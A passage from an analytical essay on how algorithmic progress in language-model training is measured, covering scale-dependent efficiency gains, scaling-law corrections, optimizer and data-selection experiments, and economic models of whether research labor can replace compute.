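| Methods with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, but the gap had been 290×. The remaining gap could come from data, many small tricks the study didn't cover, or errors in either estimate. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put total progress at perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would give over a decade, so hardware may have improved more than algorithms for very small models.

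This account also explains how researchers could measure steady progress without new inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which everyone switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, and the Transformers' advantage then grew tenfold by 2025 only because the models got bigger. In a statistical model like the one from 2024, that growth would appear as new algorithmic progress of almost 40% a year, even though the algorithm had not changed since 2018.

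In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's efficiency gain as 6.6× at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 7.2× at $10^{25}$, so it barely grows with scale. Their formula assumes that the Transformer reduces the loss by a fixed percentage. If its advantage actually grew as labs scaled up, the formula would have to attribute most of that growth to the passing of time.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. For example, ever larger mixture-of-experts models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but Gundlach and colleagues assume that their efficiency gain over dense Transformers is constant.

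That assumption may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, cites two scaling studies in which the gain from mixtures of experts keeps growing with compute. The estimated gain is 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one study and 20× at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow with compute, even more of the total came from methods that favor large runs.

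### How far the curves have to stretch

The weakness of the reconstruction is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. At the study's 40 tokens per parameter, its training run took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated much further. The largest LSTM run took about $10^{17}$ FLOP, but the comparison depends on how an LSTM would perform with $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than 100 million times as much, and nobody has any reason to train one at that scale to check.

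Small errors grow large over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP as measured, which changed the total from 3,360× to 485× or 35,860×. When they changed the exponent alone, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. This second test overstates the uncertainty because some of its curves no longer fit the experiments, but even in the first test, the highest result is 74 times the lowest.

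The comparison could also be unfair to either design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. But the models read only 128 tokens at a time, and Transformers are thought to have their greatest advantage on long texts, so the comparison might understate that advantage.

Ho reports in his essay for Epoch AI that the project was short of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. A study with a few hundred times as much compute could show whether the curves stay straight for another two orders of magnitude. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, which makes the direction of the result more credible than its size, so the 352× figure is best read as a sign that the gain was large and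 growing.

### A test at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known methods into *compute-independent* ones, whose gain is roughly constant as compute grows, and *compute-dependent* ones, which are the same as scale-dependent innovations. The largest gains were in the compute-dependent group. For example, the paper estimates the Transformer's gain at 20× to 50×, based on translation results in the original Transformer paper, and the gains from rotary encoding and layer normalization (a way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range) at about 1.7× each.

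Some of these estimates are loose. The upper figure for the Transformer comes from comparing a single model with an ensemble of older models, which inflates the older method's compute. The study's upper figure of 11× for mixtures of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways.

Sanderson and colleagues then tested several methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others.

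| Method | Group | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as predicted. But the supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, they would be useless in a large model, which can't be right for rotary encoding, since many large models use it. The training schedule may be the cause. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, although the larger model needs about 600,000 to finish training, so the test partly measured which models learn fastest at the start.

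The gains reported for the compute-dependent methods in the larger model are also hard to reconcile with the published losses. Multi-query attention and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same 50,000 steps, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition. Correcting the gains would strengthen the argument that these methods improve with scale, but two model sizes are too few to show how a gain changes with scale.

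### Better data or better models

The experiments so far varied the model and kept the training text fixed. Gundlach and colleagues note that data could have a larger effect than the 3× they assumed, and cite a September 2026 experiment that varied both model and data.

The study used one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger part of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

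The researchers trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven collections at about $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and trained other models at budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because text that is easier to predict gives a lower loss without making the model any better. They then calculated how much compute an older recipe or collection would need to reach the same score as a newer one.

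At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0× over the six years and better recipes gave 3.7×. These gains overlap, as did those from the changes to the Transformer. Measured jointly, the two improvements gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44×.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar division by a different method. Karpathy's nanochat program can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from more efficient code. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that the saving doesn't require a long series of new architectures.

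Both comparisons involve small models, and the balance may be different at the frontier. A small model can learn only so much, so it benefits from having useless text removed. A large model can learn more, and may do better with a bigger dataset of lower average quality than with many passes over a small one. Forethought cites a paper that found the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Better recipes, by contrast, often help by keeping very large runs stable, and a test at $10^{19}$ FLOP captures almost none of this benefit.

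The benchmarks probably favored data as well. Many were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the newer collections contain a lot of similar text. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, although it would probably have done better on a programming test. The experiment also left out synthetic text, text that labs pay experts to write, and everything after pretraining.

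If data provided most of the gain, labs with little compute have less reason to worry, because better data may be easier to copy than a better recipe. In the experiment, the sum of a fixed effect for the data and a fixed effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a lab can switch to a better collection and expect most of the benefit without changing its model. All seven collections are public, so the lab doesn't have to repeat the experiments used to filter them. It can also get training text from a rival's model through distillation.

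The most valuable data may be harder to get than public collections. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. Neither company publishes what it buys, and competitors can study a finished model but can't read the text it was trained on. Public collections therefore show how easily others can copy data once its owner releases it, but they are much weaker evidence about data that labs keep private.

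### Progress over a few months

Gundlach and colleagues compare methods more than a decade apart, a period in which the largest training runs grew enormously. Davidson argues that scale matters much less when a company compares this year's methods with last year's. He is interested in whether AI systems could improve AI software very quickly with almost no new hardware. Past progress would be a poor guide to that situation if it came mostly from growing compute.

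The numbers in his example are made up. A company trains its best model of 2025 with $10^{25}$ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the 2026 methods appear to be about 3.3× more efficient. Part of this gain could come from the larger run. To remove it, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

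In this example, growing compute thus inflates the gain by a third. The effect would be smaller over shorter periods, because compute has less time to grow. If the new methods arrived evenly through the year, a company that made the same comparison every three months would overstate each quarter's gain by only about 2%. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, and concludes that scale dependence has little effect on their figures. He asks the companies to publish the comparison at constant compute, which would be better evidence than an invented example.

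His argument is convincing that the scale effect hardly distorts a company's own measurements over time, but the effect could still matter a great deal when comparing companies, because two labs can differ in size by much more than one lab grows in a year. Suppose a rival in the same example has a tenth of the compute and gets all the new methods without having to develop them. If the gain keeps changing with compute at the same rate, the rival's run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP has a gain of only 1.8×, while the larger company's gain is 3.3×. Measured in 2025 methods, the larger company's lead in effective compute grows from tenfold to about eighteenfold in one year.

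### Gaining more from the same idea

The same calculation can be done with the measured curves for the LSTM and the Transformer, although the result is as uncertain as the extrapolation. A lab that trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP gained about 1,400× from switching to the Transformer, and a lab with a tenth of that compute gained about 660×. Although both labs could read the same paper, the larger lab's tenfold lead in compute became a 21-fold lead when measured by how much compute an LSTM would have needed.

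The difference looks smaller when measured by loss. The part of the loss that more compute could remove would have been 17% higher at the smaller lab than at the larger one with LSTMs, and was 23% higher with Transformers. Both labs ended up with much better models, and the larger one improved somewhat more. Gundlach and colleagues' claim that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones is therefore fairly well supported, though nobody knows how much more.

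They also suggest that limits on compute make such methods harder to discover, but only one of their two main examples supports this. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it was already visible in very small models and in the original translation results from a single machine. A team with few chips could have discovered it without knowing how large the gain would become.

The gain from better balancing model size and the amount of training text was much harder to detect in small experiments. According to the study's formula, it is only about 1.2× at $10^{20}$ FLOP, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise, but about 7× at $10^{23}$ FLOP. This is the stronger example for the view that discovery needs compute, although it accounts for 16% of the reconstructed progress, compared with 72% for the Transformer.

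Sanderson and colleagues classify a method as compute-dependent based on the scale at which it gives its main benefit, and add that researchers may often find such methods in small experiments. They think compute-rich labs may find more methods even when small experiments are enough, because those labs can run more of them and automate the search more easily, though small teams would still find some.

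Rising compute may also make scale-dependent methods easier to find. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so a researcher would need little skill or tuning to notice the advantage. The labs with the largest runs would reach that point first, and others would follow as chips became cheaper.

None of these studies could have counted an idea that a small team tried, found useless and abandoned, because the reconstructions start from methods that somebody noticed and developed. The Transformer dominates them partly because it looked good from the beginning. A method that makes small models worse and large ones better would be much stronger evidence that discovery needs compute. Gundlach and colleagues mention that such methods could exist but didn't find one in their experiments.

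## Whether small experiments show what works at large scale

Researchers who test at a small size would drop a method that harms small models, even if it would help large ones, so published research would rarely include such a method. It is easier to judge how often small tests mislead when someone has also run the larger test. The risk of being misled matters most to labs with little compute, which may have to rely on small runs.

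### The 2020 scaling laws

The mistaken 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and text came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured how loss falls as models, datasets and budgets grow, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. From these trends they concluded that the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens, $D$, should grow with compute, $C$, as follows:

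$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}.$$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Large models released over the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

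Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the rule with more than 400 models. In one of their three approaches, they fixed nine budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and trained models of several sizes at each one. A model too large for its budget is trained on too little text, and one too small can't make good use of the text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. A line through the nine best sizes gave $N \propto C^{0.49}$, and the other two approaches gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Model size and the amount of text should therefore each grow by a factor of roughly 3.2 for ten times the compute.

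A small difference in the exponent has a large effect over a long extrapolation. If the 2020 and 2022 rules agree at some compute budget, then at 10,000 times that budget the 2020 rule recommends a model more than eight times as large, trained on less than an eighth of the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at the compute budget that DeepMind had used for Gopher, $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. They trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

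The correction also came from fairly small experiments, although people usually cite this episode as a warning against them. The largest of the nine fixed compute budgets was about 0.5% of Gopher's, and the prediction held in a run almost 200 times larger. The prediction was only approximate, since one of the three approaches put the best size at 40 billion parameters rather than about 70 billion. Barnett's total of $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for the study evidently leaves out Chinchilla itself, so finding the rule took less than a fifth of the compute used to confirm it once at full size.

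### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 study's mistake on two features of its experiments. Many of the models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and every run used the same schedule for lowering the learning rate, regardless of the run's length. If the models' small size was the main problem, a lab with little compute could not have avoided the mistake.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated by deliberately repeating the mistake. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters with settings close to those of 2020 and initially got an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73. Porian and colleagues then changed the settings step by step. The table gives their results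 on one of two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

The last layer turns a model's internal numbers into a prediction over the whole vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model in the 2020 set-up. The smallest models should have stopped training before it ended, so they seemed to need more text than they did, which made it look as if larger models needed little extra. The batch size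 was also too large for the smallest models, so they got only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning rate schedule, but it changed the exponent by only 0.03. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives a related explanation, the use of early results from runs that had not finished training.

With the settings corrected, models with fewer than a billion parameters gave the same rule as Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues' largest budget was about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of Chinchilla's. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used even smaller models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), as the 2020 study had done.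 Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but make up about half of one with 20 million parameters.

So a university group could in principle have found the right rule in 2020. But both later teams knew which answer to look for. A researcher who gets 0.60 will keep looking for mistakes if they know the right answer is about 0.50, but may otherwise publish it. DeepMind's larger models showed that something was wrong, and finding the cause then took little compute.

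Small experiments also need more careful tuning than large ones. Porian and colleagues found that shorter warmup and better optimizer settings lowered the loss a lot in small runs but only slightly in larger ones. A team with little compute therefore has to use some of it to tune these settings, or it may mistake the effect of bad settings for an effect of scale.

The accuracy of scaling predictions also depends on which training runs are used to make them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that curves fitted only to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla made standard, predict poorly at other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, Chinchilla's formula averaged 0.78 and the 2020 formula 0.50. These errors matter in practice because companies now train smaller models at much higher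 ratios. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but smaller models are cheaper to run for customers.

A better formula can make more accurate predictions from the same training runs. *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 and 2022 formulas. In one test, the combined formula's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the error with Chinchilla's formula, but in another it was only 6% smaller. Researchers with little compute can work on such formulas because they can fit them to published training runs.

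### Multi-query attention

An experiment can also mislead researchers if they measure the wrong thing. In an essay for Epoch AI, Josephson cites multi-query attention as a clear example of a method with minimal benefit in small models, but the original experiment doesn't quite fit that description.

Sharing one set of keys and values among all the attention heads saves time as well as memory, because the model reloads less data for each new token. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) tested the idea on translation models with 211 million parameters and language models with 192 million. Each took two to three hours to train on a small cluster at Google.

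| Measure | Ordinary attention | Multi-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Translation quality (BLEU, higher is better) | 26.7 | 26.5 |
| Errors in predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | 29.9 | 30.2 |
| Training time per token | 13.2 microseconds | 13.0 microseconds |
| Generation time per token | 46 microseconds | 3.8 microseconds |

The method made text generation about 12 times as fast, but a researcher who compared only the loss would have rejected it. Timing a small model was enough to reveal the speedup, even if few people needed it in 2019. Compute-equivalent gain does not count this benefit because it covers only training.

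The small models couldn't show whether the slight loss of quality would matter in a large one. Four years later, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, reduced the loss by having small groups of heads share keys and values, whereas in multi-query attention all the heads share them. Its quality was close to that of ordinary attention, and it was almost as fast as multi-query attention. The researchers also showed how to convert a trained model using 5% of its original training compute. For a frontier model, even that 5% would be a very large experiment, so a lab with little compute could measure the method's speed on its own but would need help to test its quality at full size.

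### Optimizers that help less as models grow

Small tests can also make a method look too good. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, several of which supposedly made training twice as fast. They tuned each optimizer separately on models of 130 million to 520 million parameters, then tested a few of the optimizers at 1.2 billion.

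Much of the claimed advantage of other optimizers over AdamW came from poor settings for AdamW. In a widely used recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, models trained with Muon no longer did better on benchmarks than those trained with AdamW.

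For a compute-poor lab, a small experiment that overstates a method's gain is less of a problem than one that hides a good method. The lab will at least look at the overstated method, and it can train a few larger models to see whether the gain shrinks. Wen and colleagues' longest run at 1.2 billion parameters took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which costs about $3,000 at the mid-range prices that Denain and Wu used. The many tuning runs add to this cost, but a well-funded university group could still afford the check.

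It is much harder to tell whether the decline continues. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That is also a forecast from small models, and later results don't fit it well, since Muon has matched or beaten AdamW in much larger mixture-of-experts models, as described earlier. The forecast was for dense models, though, and may still be right for them.

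Differences in how experiments are run can affect results more than model size does. In its scaling study, Moonshot estimated Muon's speedup at about 1.9 times in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues found a speedup of less than 1.2 times at nearly the same size, so scale can't explain the gap, though different tuning might.

The length of training changed the ranking too. Muon was the best optimizer when models trained on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron did better at 160. Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing optimizers halfway through a run, because the rankings can reverse near the end, when the learning rate falls. Stopping early to save compute can therefore produce the wrong ranking.

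A researcher's hardware can influence which method performs best. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues, who published at about the same time, think this is largely because Semenov's group appears to have worked mostly on one to eight H100s, where small batches are convenient. Wen's group used the equivalent of about 12 H100s and batches at least four times as large. Small batches give noisier gradients, which AdEMAMix and Mars are good at smoothing. If Wen and colleagues are right, the best optimizer for a team with a few chips could be the wrong choice for a large cluster.

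### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Many of these mistakes came from settings that suited one model or method but not another. Trying dozens of learning rates on a frontier model would take too much compute, so labs need a way to find the right one using small models. The best-known way to do this is *μP* (maximal update parametrization), from a series of papers by Greg Yang and colleagues.

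The idea follows from how a layer works. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, where $n$ is called the layer's width. An optimizer such as Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. These changes mostly push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about

$$\Delta y \approx n\,\eta\,|x|,$$

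where $|x|$ is the typical size of an input. If the layer becomes twice as wide and the learning rate stays the same, each step changes the output twice as much. A rate that worked well in a narrow model can then make a wide one unstable.

μP keeps the change constant by dividing the learning rate by the width. If a rate of 0.008 is best for a model of width 256, then the hidden layers of a model with width 8,192, which is 32 times as wide, should use 0.008/32 = 0.00025. μP also adjusts the initial weights and the output layer so that the numbers inside the model stay about the same size. A lab can then search for the best rate on a narrow model and calculate the rate for a wide one.

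The calculation accounts for width but not for some other things that change in a large run, such as the number of tokens and the batch size. Many researchers therefore find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a curve through them. Wen and colleagues did this with 12 combinations of model size and training length. To check the predictions, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found. They also found that most settings need no adjustment as models grow, and that with Muon only the learning rate does.

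These techniques are very useful to a lab with little compute, because they make its comparisons fairer and save it from tuning large models. But the lab can't use them to predict whether a new method's advantage will last at larger scale. Wen and colleagues used excellent settings at every model size, and the speedups still shrank as the models grew.

### Choosing data

When a lab uses small runs to choose training data and then trains a good large model, it still doesn't know whether other data would have been better. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained models on the alternatives too. They prepared 25 versions of training text with different sources and filtering, and trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each version. They used three random starting points for each combination, for a total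 of 1,050 models.

The researchers then checked, for every pair of datasets, whether the one that did better in a small model also did better in a model with 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten benchmarks. The results from models with 150 million parameters matched those at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Training a model of the smaller size takes only about 2% of the compute needed for the larger one.

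Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling curve to several small models and extrapolating it. None led to better decisions for the same compute than picking the dataset that did best at one small size. This helps labs with little compute, because a single small run for each dataset is simpler and takes less compute than a scaling study. The result also suggests that the rankings of these datasets seldom changed with size. If they had changed often and smoothly, the curves should have had an advantage.

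Results varied a lot between benchmarks. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the compute were already informative. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, no models did better than chance except partly trained versions of the largest ones. Part of the problem is that small models get hard questions wrong whatever their training data. Measuring the probability a model assigns to the right answer, rather than only whether it chooses that answer, shows progress earlier. With such measures, experiments using just 0.01% of the compute predicted the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests.

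An accuracy of 80% is useful, but it would still mean about 60 wrong decisions among the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets. A lab that made ten choices this way would get all ten right only about 11% of the time, assuming the errors were independent. The mistakes are probably most common between datasets that are almost equally good, where a wrong choice does little harm. A lab with plenty of compute can repeat the close comparisons at a larger size, while other labs have to accept the risk.

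The main limitation of *DataDecide* is that its largest models were still small. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so a final run of $10^{25}$ FLOP is roughly 17,000 times larger. The results are strong evidence that a $30 run can guide a $1,300 run, but much weaker evidence that a $1,300 run can guide a $20 million run. *DataDecide* might miss changes like the one described earlier, where there is evidence that filtering helps less as compute grows.

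### Frontier runs and the pace of progress

The history of AI progress provides a rough test of whether near-frontier experiments are necessary. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so all the world's chips together could now run fewer of these experiments than they could ten years ago. Davidson has argued that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. Researchers presumably learned enough from smaller experiments.

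One weakness of this argument is that old methods, such as the Transformer, help more as runs get larger, which could hide a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

Davidson himself has pointed out a second weakness. No lab has the whole world's compute, and what matters for a lab's research is how many large experiments it can run itself. If a near-frontier experiment uses 1% of the compute of the largest final run, the number a lab could afford is

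$$E = \frac{C_{\text{total}}}{0.01\,C_{\text{frontier}}} = 100\,\frac{C_{\text{total}}}{C_{\text{frontier}}},$$

where $C_{\text{total}}$ is all the lab's compute and $C_{\text{frontier}}$ is the compute of the frontier run. A lab with ten times as much compute as its final run could do 1,000 such experiments. If both quantities grow a hundredfold, it can still do 1,000. Davidson guesses that the number fell a little over the past decade, because final runs grew faster than labs' total compute, but that it changed far less than either quantity. Progress could then have continued at the same pace even if near-frontier experiments were essential.

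Labs' compute can grow faster than the world's if they take a larger share of it, and they still have room to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At Anthropic, near-frontier experiments may even have become easier to afford. By You's estimate, the company now spends about $40 billion a year on compute, while most of its 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. At Denain and Wu's mid-range prices, an experiment with 1% of that compute costs $2.2 million. If a quarter of the spending went to such experiments, which is only a guess, Anthropic could run about 4,500 a year. The number would be smaller if its largest models used much more compute.

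Davidson's reply removes the evidence that labs don't need large experiments, but it isn't evidence that they do. A roughly constant $E$ fits both views, because progress would also have continued if small experiments had been enough.

By Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai, a compute-poor lab, spent about $7.10 on other research compute for each dollar of final runs. That was enough for 710 experiments that each cost 1% as much as its final runs. OpenAI could have afforded 940 by the same measure. But 1% of OpenAI's spending on final runs was about $4.8 million, and Z.ai's whole research budget outside final runs would have paid for only 40 experiments of that size. Z.ai could test ideas thoroughly for models like its own, but it would have had far less opportunity to find methods that work only in larger ones.

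In reply to Davidson, Josephson argues that the meaning of a "small" experiment has changed. A week on 100 H100s at 40% utilization gives about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That is about 0.2% of a final run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but it is 12 times GPT-2's training compute and more than most independent researchers can afford. He thinks experiments of this size, guided by good judgment, are often enough to reveal a method that needs scale to work. If so, leading labs could keep an advantage over everyone else without constant near-frontier runs.

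Experiments also don't have to be close to frontier scale to find ideas that work there. The larger model in the original Transformer paper took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train, and labs now use descendants of that design in runs more than 400,000 times larger. If results were useful only within a factor of 100 of the final run, most old discoveries would have stopped working as models grew. Many other ideas that looked promising at the original Transformer's scale did fail in larger models, and labs needed larger runs to find out which ones would work.

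## Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

A lab that lacks the compute for larger runs may still have excellent researchers, who could choose better experiments and learn more from each one. Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the inputs are research labor and experiment compute, and the output is the pace of algorithmic progress. For a lab short of compute, the most important number is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

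### Labor in place of compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a common production function with a constant elasticity:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labor, $\gamma$ is the weight of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. In the full model, progress also slows as ideas get harder to find and as researchers get in each other's way. The examples below leave out both effects, so progress in them is proportional to $F$.

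Suppose a compute-poor lab has a tenth of a rich lab's compute, and both inputs have equal weight. The table shows its pace as a percentage of the rich lab's.

| Elasticity | Pace with equal labor | Pace with ten times the labor | Labor needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 302% | 2.8× |
| 1 | 32% | 100% | 10× |
| 0.83 | 28% | 60% | 81× |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | No amount is enough |

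With an elasticity above 1, good researchers can replace most of the missing compute. At 1, a shortage of compute always slows the lab, but enough extra labor can make up for it. Below 1, extra labor helps less and less until the pace reaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. At zero, the lab needs compute and labor in fixed proportions, as a trucking company needs one driver for each truck.

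When the elasticity is just below 1, small differences in it have large effects. At 0.83, the poor lab needs 81 times the labor to keep up, and below about 0.77 it can't keep up at all. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that even at 0.83, unlimited labor could make progress about 30 times as fast on the same chips. At that limit, the poor lab in the table's example would move at about three times the rich lab's current pace.

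"Labor" here means the amount of useful work done, not the number of employees. A researcher who is twice as productive counts double, but doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles labor, because they have to coordinate and some duplicate each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore measures the benefit of AI assistance by comparing it to having the same employees work faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. A fourfold gain means the company would value AI assistance as much as having its staff work four times as fast without AI. By the same measure, a small team of exceptional researchers could supply more labor than a much larger team of ordinary ones.

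### An example with Greenblatt's formula

The post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is also the source of Greenblatt's formula for the rate of progress, $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labor and $C$ is compute. Tadepalli used it to divide the credit between the two. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 and gives labor slightly more weight. Ten times the labor makes progress $10^{0.55} \approx 3.5$ times as fast, and ten times the compute makes it $10^{0.45} \approx 2.8$ times as fast. A lab with the same labor as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress about 35% as fast, and it would need 6.6 times the labor to match its rival's speed.

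The result is very different if neither input can replace the other. Suppose a lab already has more good ideas than its chips can test. Ten times the labor would then not speed up progress, because the lab couldn't test the extra ideas. Ten times the compute could make progress up to ten times as fast, until the researchers ran out of ideas to test.

Z.ai spent about one twenty-fourth as much as OpenAI on research compute outside final runs. By Greenblatt's formula, it would need about 13 times OpenAI's labor to make discoveries as quickly, which is hardly plausible even with excellent researchers. With equal labor, its pace would be about 24% of OpenAI's, well above the 4% expected if labor could not replace compute at all. Neither percentage includes what Z.ai can learn from its rivals.

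The exponents are a modeling choice, and compute may need a larger one. When the elasticity is 1, an efficient company divides its spending between labor and compute in proportion to their exponents. Barlark reports that Tadepalli makes this point using Epoch AI's estimates, in which AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If the companies have found the right balance, these estimates imply an exponent below 0.5 for labor.

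### Evidence from four labs

Nobody can run two copies of OpenAI with different amounts of compute, so Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use more compute per employee. It will use 10% more if the elasticity is 1, 28% more if it is 2.58, and no more if it is zero. The equation for a company in a given year is

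$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant},$$
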